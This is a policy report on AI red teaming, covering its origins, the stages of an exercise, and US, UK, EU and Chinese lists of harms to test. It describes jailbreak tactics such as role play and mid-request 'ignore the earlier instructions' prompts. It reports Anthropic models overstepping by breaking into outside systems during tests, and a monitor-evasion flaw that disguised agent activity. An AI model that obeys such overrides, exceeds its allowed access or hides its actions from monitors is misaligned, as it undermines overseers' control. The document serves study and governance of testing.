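# Policy debates over red teaming of AI models: who sets the rules and what governments have asked for

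## What red teaming is and how it became a matter of government policy

AI red teaming is a structured attempt to make an AI model or system fail or cause harm, so that its makers can fix the flaws. The testers act as hostile or careless users. They may try to get a chatbot to write a scam message, get a forbidden request past an image generator's filters, or see whether a model will help someone build a weapon. The practice became a normal step in releasing a model soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year governments were asking for it by name. They have since sought it through voluntary promises, reporting laws, legal duties to test and their own testing teams, though they have not always meant the same thing by the term.

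### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from the military, though accounts of its origin differ. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) begins its history in 1812, when Prussian officers took up Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for their own troops and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and traces the red to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War exercises. Both accounts may be right. By the Cold War, a red team was a group of colleagues ordered to think and act like the opponent.

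Computer security had borrowed the idea by 1971, when the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against its Multics operating system, according to The CyberWire, a security news outlet. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency had red teams probing classified systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now defines a red team as a group with authority to simulate adversarial attacks on an organisation's systems, WTOP (2026) reports. Success here is fairly easy to recognise because the team either gets into the network or doesn't.

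Generative AI broadened the meaning of red teaming. AI red teams still look for security holes, but Gillespie and colleagues observe that the term increasingly covers provoking a model into hateful, pornographic, biased or wrong answers. In this kind of testing, a tester types a sentence rather than breaking into a system, and someone then has to judge whether the reply is harmful.

Specialists disagree about what red teaming should cover. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming, which should therefore include attacks on the ordinary software around a model. Majumdar and colleagues draw on the older military practice of questioning a plan before anyone carries it out, and their red team would start by asking whether a product needs AI at all. A law based on either view would impose a much wider duty than testing a model with hostile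 prompts before launch.

### One exercise, step by step

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, is a useful guide to red teaming. It divides an exercise into four stages: planning, attacking, analysing and acting on the results. Ofcom staff interviewed experts and companies for the paper and joined some live exercises. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media and search services to assess and reduce the risk that users come across illegal content or content harmful to children. The paper is not binding, but Ofcom left open the possibility of recommending red teaming in its codes of practice later.

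Suppose a bank is about to put a customer-service chatbot on its website and worries that it will give advice that enables fraud. The bank must first define the harm, which is hard because an explanation of how phishing emails work is useful to both thieves and their targets. The bank might settle on two kinds of bad reply: text that a thief could send to a victim unchanged, and advice that leads an honest customer to hand over money or a password.

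Red teaming is more effective when the flaw it looks for is clearly defined. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that the method works when, after a successful attack, "everyone can agree that the red-team has found a flaw". A chatbot that reveals a hidden credit card number meets that standard, but a finding that a chatbot is unfair meets it only if the parties have first agreed on what fairness means.

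Next the bank chooses testers. Ofcom suggests a mixture of generalists such as software testers, people who know the harm, and engineers who can automate parts of the work. Here that might mean a fraud investigator, a security tester and a programmer. Together they write scenarios, of which Ofcom found three common types:

- In ordinary use, a customer asks in good faith whether to answer a text message requesting a PIN, and the testers watch for dangerous advice.
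- In deliberate misuse, a tester poses as a fraudster and asks for a convincing message from the bank.
- In a test of the safety filters, the tester makes the same request with misspelt words or criminal slang.

The testers then attack the chatbot. They might ask it to answer as a character in a story, forbid it to use phrases of refusal, or tell it halfway through a harmless request to ignore the earlier instructions. A model that resists each trick alone often fails when several are combined. People usually write the first prompts by hand, because they can follow up on a weak spot as soon as they notice it. A language model can then produce thousands of variations.

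The team records and scores every prompt and reply. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which is the number of prompts that produced the defined harm divided by the number tried. If 300 of the bank's 10,000 prompts yield usable fraud advice, the rate is 3 per cent.

That single number can mislead. If 1,000 of the prompts used role play and 200 of those succeeded, while the other 9,000 produced 100 successes, the success rate would be 20 per cent for role play and about 1.1 per cent for everything else. Had the team used role play in half its prompts, with the same rates, the overall figure for the same chatbot would have been about 10.6 per cent rather than 3 per cent. Ofcom therefore warns against comparing one exercise with another, and a law that set a pass mark would also have to specify the prompts.

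Scoring also takes judgement. ActiveFence, a safety company whose work Ofcom describes, separates refusals from replies in which the model failed to understand the request. Both are harmless today, but the second may become harmful once a more capable model understands the request.

The last step is repair, in which the bank can retrain the model, block the kinds of prompt that worked, screen the replies, or hold back the chatbot. Ofcom stresses that red teaming only finds problems, and experts told its staff that some firms skip the repair because they are eager to launch. A patient fraudster might find a weakness that appears only after a long conversation, say of more than 20 exchanges, but one expert said firms are less likely to fix such a weakness because few ordinary users would get that far.

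Ofcom also estimated the labour, using an imaginary social media service that tests a chatbot for eating-disorder content with 10,000 prompts. The work would take a team of 12 a total of 143 person-days, excluding computing and the cost of any repairs. Running the attacks takes only 55 of those days, and the rest go to planning (43), analysis (30) and the report (15). Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI invited about 50 experts to test it for 10 to 40 hours each, or about 60 to 250 eight-hour days in total. A large company could therefore manage an exercise of this kind.

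### What red teaming is not

Red teaming is one kind of evaluation, which is any planned measurement of what a model can do or tends to do. Another kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that testers give to every model in the same way. Ofcom describes a benchmark from ML Commons, an industry and research group, that has more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Its scores can be used to rank models, which red teaming does not allow. But a red team can try a new scam the same afternoon fraudsters invent it, while a benchmark takes longer to change.

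An audit examines the company as well as the AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, who gives assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards. An auditor at the bank might ask whether the red-team exercise took place as described, whether anyone acted on the findings, and who approved the launch. The auditor might also attack the chatbot, but does not have to. A company can therefore do extensive red teaming without ever being audited, and Friedler and colleagues warn against treating a completed exercise as a seal of approval, since it covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

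Testers can attack either a model or a product built on it. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A product adds instructions, filters, a user interface and often access to other software or private data. The bank probably did not train its own model but rents one from the developer that did. That developer may have tested thoroughly for fraud in general without knowing that the bank's chatbot can see account balances. The bank knows its customers but may never see the developer's full results. Ofcom names Snap, which built its MyAI chatbot on generative AI, among the companies that run or commission tests on their own applications. A rule that covers only the developer misses flaws that appear when somebody builds a product, and one that covers only the bank leaves it trying to fix a model it cannot retrain.

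Finally, the testers may be insiders or outsiders. External red teaming is done by people the developer does not employ. Snap paid hackers a bounty for each weakness they found in its image tools and chatbot, and Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's AI safety team who was surprised that many of the successful hackers knew little about AI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six popular chatbots on its own initiative. Government experts may also test models. These outsiders differ in their access to the model and their freedom to publish, so a law that calls only for "external" testing leaves much about the arrangement undecided.

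### The definition in Executive Order 14110

In May 2023 the White House backed a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and that year it also obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. President Joe Biden then included red teaming in an executive order on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", "often in a controlled environment" and together with developers. Under the order's definition, dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" perform the testing.

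The words "often" and "most often" describe common practice without requiring it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition is broader than the usual one in security because it covers more than security flaws and does not strictly require an attack.

The bank's test could take very different forms. Two employees might spend an afternoon working through a list of suspicious questions, note a few bad answers and file the list. Or outside fraud specialists might spend three months testing the chatbot, with its filters switched on and then off, and publish what they find. Both could count as structured testing for flaws. The definition doesn't specify who does the testing or how much access they get, so a tester might have the same chat window as any customer or might be able to inspect the model's inner workings. Its examples of flaws range from discriminatory outputs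 to risks from misuse, and it doesn't rank them. It covers only finding flaws and doesn't require anyone to repair the chatbot or delay the launch.

A second gap is that the order defined red teaming in terms of an "AI system", which can mean a whole product, while its separate duty to report test results to the government applied to certain powerful models. A developer could meet that duty by reporting tests of a model that would behave differently when customers used it.

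Some of this vagueness was deliberate, as Biden left the details to NIST and gave it 270 days to produce guidelines for the tests. In February 2024 researchers, company staff and officials met in Pittsburgh to help, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records how little agreement they had to build on. Hoda Heidari, a professor there, presented her group's review of six recent industry exercises, which could all truthfully be called red teaming but had little in common. The teams ranged from subject experts to random samples of community members to language models attacking other models. Companies differed in whether they tested once or in rounds, and in whether they published examples of bad behaviour or judged their findings too sensitive to release. They often gave no details of how they fixed the problems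 they found.

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, but in June 2026 he signed a new order that provided for collaborative testing of models before release. The Record reported that the Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the provision but complained that the administration had rescinded an earlier order that did some of the same things.

### The parts of a red-teaming rule

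To address the confusion, Heidari listed questions to settle before, during and after an exercise. Lawmakers face similar questions and some others. When a rule doesn't address one of them, the developer usually decides.

- Models covered: does the rule apply to every model or only to the most capable, and does it reach products that other companies build on them?
- Harms: must the testers look for fraud, discrimination, help with weapons, or whatever the company considers important, and who defines a failure?
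- Testers: may the developer's own staff do the work, or must outsiders take part, and who selects and pays them?
- Access: do the testers get an ordinary user's chat window, a version without safety filters, or the model's internals, and how much time and computing power do they have?
- Timing: does the test come before release, after it, or again whenever the developer changes the model?
- Who sees the results: do they stay inside the company, go to a regulator, or reach customers and the public, and can anyone check them?
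- Consequences: after a bad result, must the developer repair the model, tell someone, or delay the release, or may it carry on as planned?

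## Which harms must be tested

The bank in the earlier example tested its chatbot only for fraud, so its 3 per cent success rate covers only fraud. The same chatbot might give worse advice to customers who write in Polish, or reveal one customer's balance to another. The team would probably miss both faults because none of its prompts tested for them. Whoever writes the list of harms therefore decides most of what an exercise can find. When a government writes the list, it makes a political choice about which harms count as AI safety problems and which to leave to the courts, the market or the people who suffer them.

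Red teaming takes too much labor to cover every harm, so someone has to choose which ones to test. Ofcom's hypothetical test for eating-disorder content took 143 person-days. At that rate, testing for a dozen harms would take 1,716 person-days, or nearly eight years of one person's work. The true figure would be lower because a team can reuse its tools and some of its planning, but testing for one harm, such as malware, would still leave less time for others, such as discrimination.

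### The case for a short list and the case for a long one

People who argue about which harms to list for testing mostly fall into two camps. One wants testing centred on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The other also wants testers to look for discrimination, breaches of privacy, false information and harm to users. This second camp worries that a harm left off the list may get no public testing at all, though few in it would drop the weapons tests.

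One argument for a short list is that some harms are much more severe than others. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, thousands of people could die before the developer withdraws the model, whereas a shop that gives a wrong answer about a refund can pay the money back. Governments also know things about weapons that companies do not, and would rather not share them. LawAI, a legal think tank, wrote that giving the US government the staff, expertise and powers to guard against weapons risks "should be a bipartisan priority".

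Severe harms can also look easier to measure. It is clear whether a model broke into a practice network, just as it is with a human red team. For biological weapons, testers can measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. They might ask 50 volunteers to plan a difficult laboratory procedure using a search engine, and another 50 to do so using the search engine and the model. Experts then mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the first group averages 40 marks out of 100 and the second averages 55, the uplift is 15 marks.

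Critics reply that likelihood matters as well as severity. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, noted recent studies in which chatbots gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond a search engine. An attacker would still need skill, materials and a laboratory. But those studies tested models that are now very old, so the 2024 finding is no guide to a model released in late 2026. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to Parliament that the abilities most relevant to national security had shown a clear upward trend over the previous 18 months.

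The claim about measurement is weaker than it looks, because the uplift in the example depends on whether the volunteers are school-leavers or biology graduates, how long they have, and whether a good written plan predicts success in the lab. In November 2026 the US government was still asking the public how to measure uplift well, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft.

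Supporters of a long list point to harms that are already happening. NIST's Profile collects many examples. When asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors and judges, image generators showed too few women, people from racial minorities and people with disabilities. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online and briefly pushed down the stock market. Chatbots invented legal material, and people in distress who confided in them reacted badly to unhelpful replies. In their essay on red teaming, Gillespie and his co-authors complain that many exercises focus more on "ungrounded, existential risks" than on present ones.

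The description of loss of control as "ungrounded" has become harder to defend. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were recklessly pursuing their assigned tasks and were not trying to escape, but a developer that had left loss of control off its list of harms to test would still have had to explain why.

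A better objection to the long list is that red teaming suits some everyday harms poorly. As the previous section noted, Friedler and colleagues want a flaw that everyone can recognise once the attack succeeds, but a single rejected job application doesn't show discrimination. To find it, a tester might give a hiring tool 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the names. If the tool recommends interviews for 300 applicants under one set of names and 240 under the other, the gap is six percentage points, which is as solid a measurement as any uplift score. Measuring discrimination this way takes a planned comparison rather than a clever attack. If a rule calls for "red teaming" in the sense of hostile prompts only, testers will tend to miss discrimination.

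People then have to agree on what to compare the model with. If a bank's chatbot answers correctly 95 per cent of the time in English and 80 per cent in Punjabi, and the telephone line it replaced was right 70 per cent of the time for Punjabi speakers, their service is 15 points worse than English speakers get but 10 points better than it was before. NIST acknowledged in a footnote that people disagree about the right baseline, and avoided the problem by choosing examples in which somebody ends up worse off than with no AI at all. That was sensible for a guidance document, but a regulator assessing an actual chatbot would have to choose a baseline.

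Another argument is that companies already have incentives to fix some harms. Gillespie and colleagues observe that business customers already ask for chatbots that do not make things up, and that the first company to make its products reliable could capture the market. Legal liability adds to this pressure. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false claim by its customer-support chatbot. Someone who favours a short list could reasonably conclude that public money should go to the dangers that no customer will pay to remove. But customers pay to avoid their own losses, and an applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's hiring tool is not the developer's customer and may never learn that a tool was involved.

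### NIST's twelve risks

The long list had its best moment in American policy in July 2024, when NIST published the Generative AI Profile. President Biden's executive order of 2023 had called for it. NIST drew on an open working group and several rounds of public comment, and it offered the result as voluntary advice to any organisation that builds or uses generative AI. The Profile names 12 risks. NIST suggests that readers could sort them into three groups:

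- Malfunctions: confident false answers, which NIST calls confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias, including worse performance in some languages; and components from suppliers whom nobody has vetted.
- Misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with hacking, along with attacks on the AI system itself; large-scale false information; obscene or abusive images; and unhealthy relations between people and machines, such as over-reliance or emotional attachment.
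- Wider effects on society: environmental damage from the energy that models use, and the copying of protected work.

The remaining risk is to privacy, and it belongs in all three groups. A model can accidentally leak personal details from its training data, a stalker can use the model to piece together facts about a victim, and collecting the training data affects everyone whose details it contains.

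The list of 12 risks is meant for managing risk in general, and a red team could not test all of it. Hostile prompts can draw out a leaked address or a racist caricature, but they cannot show how much electricity a data centre used or whether a supplier obtained its data lawfully. A law that required red teaming for all 12 risks would therefore demand some tests that no red team can run.

NIST also limited the Profile to risks with existing evidence behind them and set aside speculative dangers from more advanced future systems. It therefore left out loss of control. It included weapons, although the studies it described had found little effect so far and it wrote of the danger mainly in the future tense. A strict evidence test might have excluded weapons too. NIST may have had good reasons for treating the two risks differently, but it did not decide on evidence alone.

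### What the Trump administration took out and put in

With Biden's order gone, the White House set out its own priorities on 23 July 2025 in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which is available in full from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The administration told NIST to remove any mention of misinformation, climate change, and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework.

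The instruction applied to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the older and more general voluntary guide that the Profile supplements. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that this framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The Profile does, in its definition of risks to "information integrity". Editing only the framework would therefore remove no specific mention of misinformation, but if NIST also edits the Profile, it could remove one of the 12 risks.

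Bias is a harder question for NIST's editors. The 2023 framework lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. The Profile's definition of bias covers discrimination and unequal performance without using the words "diversity", "equity" or "inclusion". An official could therefore read the instruction to remove references to DEI literally and keep the risk of bias, or treat all concern with unequal results as a reference to DEI and delete it. NIST says on the framework's website that it is preparing a revised version, whose wording will show which reading it adopted.

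Under the same plan, NIST's testing centre, CAISI, was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, working with their developers and with agencies that know about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The administration reasoned that American models are ahead, so the dangers in them today indicate what foreign adversaries will have later. CAISI was also to examine adversaries' AI systems for security holes, backdoors and malign foreign influence, particularly where American infrastructure depends on those systems.

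Political bias became one of the harms to test for when the administration asked CAISI to study frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. For American models, the administration relied on government contracts, which federal agencies were to sign only with developers who kept their large language models "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". CSET noted that Trump put this purchasing rule into effect the same day with an executive order entitled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.

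The plan still left some room to test for the older concerns. It also asked NIST and CAISI to publish guidelines that federal agencies could use to evaluate AI systems "for compliance with existing law". Existing law forbids discrimination in employment, credit and housing, so an agency that enforces those laws could use the guidelines to test AI systems for such discrimination. The plan does not require this testing, so the decision rests with each agency's leadership.

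American federal testing has since narrowed further, as far as outsiders can tell. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 singles out models only by their cyber abilities. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public therefore cannot check the full list of harms. Work on misuse continues under new vocabulary, as the November draft on uplift shows. The "SI" in the draft's title stands for "Super Intelligence", the name that Trump wants the country to use for AI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign. For the same reason, NIST's notice calls the centre CAISSI.

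### Britain's institute drops bias

The British government shortened its list of harms five months before the Action Plan. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had declined to sign an international statement on AI at a summit in Paris.

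Kyle explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would test models wherever they came from, whether or not they were open to download.

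It is unclear how much changed in practice. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said publicly that it had focused on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. That seems to conflict with Sunak's promise. The two can be reconciled if the institute had never done much testing for bias, in which case the government was mainly withdrawing a promise rather than ending existing work. However, the institute's remit had included AI's wider effects on society as well as the risk of AI becoming autonomous. Kyle kept the autonomy risk, warning in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore them.

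Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias explicitly cut from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against the technology. These scandals are good evidence that biased systems ruin lives, but weaker evidence that a frontier-model institute would have prevented them. In the best-known Dutch case, tax officials used a purpose-built risk-scoring system and wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. No test of a general-purpose chatbot would have covered that system.

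Kyle responded to the concern by assigning work on bias to other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds projects to reduce discrimination in AI. This makes some sense, because the people who can tell whether a model can give dangerous information about nerve agents are not usually experts in employment law. But Kyle did not say that anyone in the challenge would test the newest models before release, whereas the institute had access to those models and staff able to examine them. Birtwistle said that after the change it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address these harms meaningfully.

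AI Now (2025), an American research institute critical of the large AI companies, criticised the change for a different reason. It took the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence, and argued that the cyber vulnerabilities of such systems create security risks of their own. On this view, a serious list of security harms would include those from the state's own use of the technology, whereas Kyle's list is mostly about what criminals and hostile powers might do with it.

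Both governments kept the harms that involve an adversary. Severity alone does not explain why fraud stayed on the British list while bias came off, since fraud is far less deadly than a pandemic. Fraudsters, hackers and bomb-makers all fit the old idea of red teaming, in which the tester plays the opponent, but a hiring tool can treat women unfairly without anyone attacking it. Red teaming's military origins have probably made it easier to see harms without an adversary as someone else's responsibility.

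### One answer, two verdicts

The American government has both removed and added political bias as a harm to test for. Testers cannot score it until somebody defines a neutral answer. They would need that definition to score, for example, a chatbot that is asked by a customer whether human activity is causing climate change, replies that people have caused nearly all the warming since the nineteenth century, and ends by saying that some politicians dispute this.

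One tester judges replies by balance, so she expects a neutral answer to give the main political positions equal weight and endorse none. She fails the reply because it takes a side in an ongoing political dispute and gives the other side one sentence. Her colleague judges replies by accuracy, so he expects a neutral answer to follow the evidence, whichever party that suits, and to hold back only where evidence cannot settle the matter. He passes the same reply. If the chatbot had given half its answer to each side, she would have passed it and he would have failed it for misleading the customer.

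The choice between the balance standard and the accuracy standard can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has 100 political questions, 40 about facts that are well established but politically disputed and 60 about values, such as how high taxes should be. Chatbot A follows the evidence on the 40 and sets out both sides on the 60, while chatbot B gives both sides equal weight on all 100. A fails 40 per cent of the questions under the balance standard and none under the accuracy standard, and B's results are the reverse, so each developer could truthfully advertise a perfect score.

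The Action Plan's wording does not settle which tester is right. "Objective" favours accuracy, and elsewhere in the plan the administration said it wanted AI that "objectively reflects truth". "Free from top-down ideological bias" adds a third idea, which is how the bias got into the model. A bias would break the rule if a developer trained it in on purpose, but might not if the model picked it up by accident from the internet. A red team sees only the model's replies, which could be identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, somebody would have to examine the developer's training instructions, which is closer to auditing than to red teaming.

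Governments can define harm in opposite ways. If a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, a tester applying Chinese content rules would record a success, while a CAISI tester looking for censorship would record a failure. More testing would not resolve the disagreement, because the two testers are applying different standards to the same reply.

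### Whose values define a failure

Most decisions about which harms to test never reach a government. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft's research arm, describe red teams that had to make up their own categories of harm while designers were still wondering which harms to look for. The researchers write that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content, but seldom explain how they decide what is harmful or whether their staff are the right people to judge. OpenAI said it starts with a hypothesis about which areas are riskiest, tests those, and adjusts. This is a reasonable method, but the first guess has a large influence on the result.

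Their main evidence is a parallel with social media. In the early years, platforms had engineers and other employees decide which posts to remove, and a common rule of thumb was "Feel bad? Take it down". Staff easily noticed content that upset them, but because they did not resemble the users, platforms often underestimated the abuse that women, ethnic minorities and gay and transgender people were receiving. When the public eventually learned how these decisions were made, the secrecy became a political liability. The categories that AI red teams use, such as hate speech, self-harm and terrorism, closely resemble the old moderation categories.

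The essay argues from history and acknowledges that it presents no new empirical study, so it does not prove that AI red teams are missing the same things. Outsiders have had little chance to study commercial red teams, which is part of the essay's complaint. The parallel with moderation also helps to explain pressure from the opposite direction. Some critics think that safety testing produces "woke AI", just as some users thought that moderators were censoring them. A more varied team would notice more harms, but its members would still disagree about the climate answer.

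A rule could make the judgement visible by requiring a developer to publish its definition of each failure, with some borderline replies and the verdict on each. Readers who prefer balance to accuracy, or the reverse, could then recalculate the score. This would work well for political slant, hate speech and unequal treatment, but badly for weapons, where the borderline replies might help an attacker. The short list of harms is therefore also the hardest for the public to check.

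Adding harms to the list can also distress the people who test for them. To test for harassment or trafficking, a person has to imagine being the harasser or trafficker, write what they would write, and read the model's response. Gillespie and colleagues warn that testers may suffer "moral injury", the distress of repeatedly acting against one's own conscience, as well as the kind of trauma that content moderators have suffered. Organisers can give warnings, let testers refuse a topic and encourage breaks. The 2023 DEF CON event had therapists on call, and its organisers took it as a good sign that nobody used them, but Gillespie and colleagues respond that people who need help often do not ask for it. When a government adds a disturbing harm to its list, somebody has to do this work, and few policies on red teaming mention it.

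### The lists side by side

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI singles out four risks, including large-scale manipulation of people, while China's standard for generative AI services lists 31, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values".

| Government | Source of the list | Harms named | What the list applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | NIST's Generative AI Profile | Weapons; hacking; false answers; false information; violent or hateful content; abusive images; bias; privacy; over-reliance; copyright; environment; suppliers | Any organisation that chooses to follow it |
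| US, 2025 | AI Action Plan | Weapons; cyberattacks; backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems; Communist Party talking points and censorship in Chinese models | CAISI's own evaluations |
| UK, 2025 | Kyle's letter | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; fraud and other crime; risks from the models themselves | The AI Security Institute's research and testing |
| EU, 2025 | Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
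| China, 2024 onwards | Standard for generative AI services | Politically forbidden content; discrimination; commercial wrongdoing; violations of personal rights; unreliable answers in sensitive uses | Services offered to the public in China |

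## Who should do the testing and who pays

To test for a harm on the list, the bank in the earlier example could have its own programmers attack the chatbot, hire a security firm, give a regulator's experts access, or wait for a curious customer to try. Each would probably find different faults, and the public would have different reasons to believe or doubt each report.

In September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two research organisations, ran an online workshop on red teaming to inform the British government. Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* that the participants wanted governments to consider who does the testing and in what setting. A red team works better when its members understand the harm and the people likely to cause it. The participants also warned that red teaming "is not a governance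 mechanism in itself", and they wanted any legal requirement to cover a company's whole approach to managing risk.

The usual arrangements look like this, though contracts vary:

| Tester | Who selects | Who pays | Usual access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | Up to everything the company has | The developer |
| Outsiders the developer hires or invites | The developer | Usually the developer | Anything from a chat window to a desk in the office | Whoever the contract allows |
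| Government bodies | The government | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to or the law compels | The government |
| Researchers the developer did not choose | The researchers themselves | Universities, donors or the researchers | The same as any customer | The researchers, within the developer's terms of use |

### Six early exercises

The review of six industry exercises that Hoda Heidari presented in Pittsburgh comes from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a longer study by her group at Carnegie Mellon. The study drew on company reports and news stories. Microsoft chose experts to test Bing Chat, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Anthropic did for Claude 2. For an early version of Claude, Anthropic paid crowdworkers instead. At DEF CON, conference attendees attacked models from several companies, and DeepMind used one language model to attack another, Gopher.

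The time allowed for testing varied widely. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and conference attendees had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and each person at DEF CON got only one task. Some hurried testers kept repeating the kinds of attack that had already worked, so harms that take longer to provoke may have gone untested. Experts sometimes received a version without safety filters, while crowdworkers had only the ordinary interface.

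Only three of the six organisers published examples of what went wrong. Anthropic published the most, releasing all 38,961 of its crowdworkers' attacks. None of the organisers published the full cost. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests had missed, but none led a company to withhold its model. Outsiders have so few details of the repairs that they cannot tell whether the companies fixed the faults or would have launched regardless of the results.

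Academic researchers used the term "red teaming" just as loosely. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers on red teaming and related attacks by the harm they tested for. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaked private data. The rest covered both or neither. Feffer and colleagues think the disputed harms have received too much of the effort. But the ratio depends partly on how they sorted the harms. They count bomb-building instructions as disputed, for example, reasoning that some people would accept them in some contexts.

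"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concludes that red teaming is useful, but that treating it as the answer to every AI safety concern verges on "security theater". The paper draws on six old exercises, known only from what companies chose to disclose, so it cannot show how developers test today.

### The developer's own staff

Employees can begin testing while the model is still in training, and the company does not have to share its secrets with outsiders. Employees may also be better at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. For example, a model might solve 20 of 100 hacking tasks when a tester just asks it to, but 55 when the tester gives it software tools and several attempts. A tester who tried only the first method would greatly underestimate what criminals could eventually do with the model.

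*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers have a large advantage in testing because they employ much of the best technical talent and know which techniques work on their own models. Those techniques can differ a great deal from one model to the next, and the paper describes the field as more art than science.

They argue that lawmakers and standards bodies should not yet prescribe testing methods in detail. But they also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, because competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety. So they want independent third parties to test for dangerous abilities and regulators to watch closely, perhaps from permanent desks in the developers' offices. They cite a survey of 51 specialists in AI safety and governance, 98 per cent of whom agreed that leading developers should commission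 external red teams before releasing powerful models.

Staff can also miss faults because they are familiar with a system. In March 2026, Anthropic let one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the visitor found a setting that made an agent's activity look like something else when changed, so that the monitors would probably miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Staff had missed it, and the visitor found it only after getting nearly the same access as they had. This is a single case, and it concerned monitoring rather than elicitation, but it suggests that much of the insiders' advantage comes from their access, which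 a developer can share.

Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team, despite its access to the model, may never recommend blocking a release, because that advice conflicts with its members' interests. An outside team might recommend blocking a release but has no power to block one. The researchers suggest mixed teams of insiders and outsiders, along with a duty to disclose what the team advised and what the company then did.

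### Outsiders the developer chooses

OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) set out the company's method in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*.

OpenAI's staff choose the areas they think riskiest, then look for outside testers who know those areas. They gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power when testing GPT-4, but were more concerned with misleading pictures and bias for DALL-E 3. They also consider testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. The testers can then propose other areas to examine.

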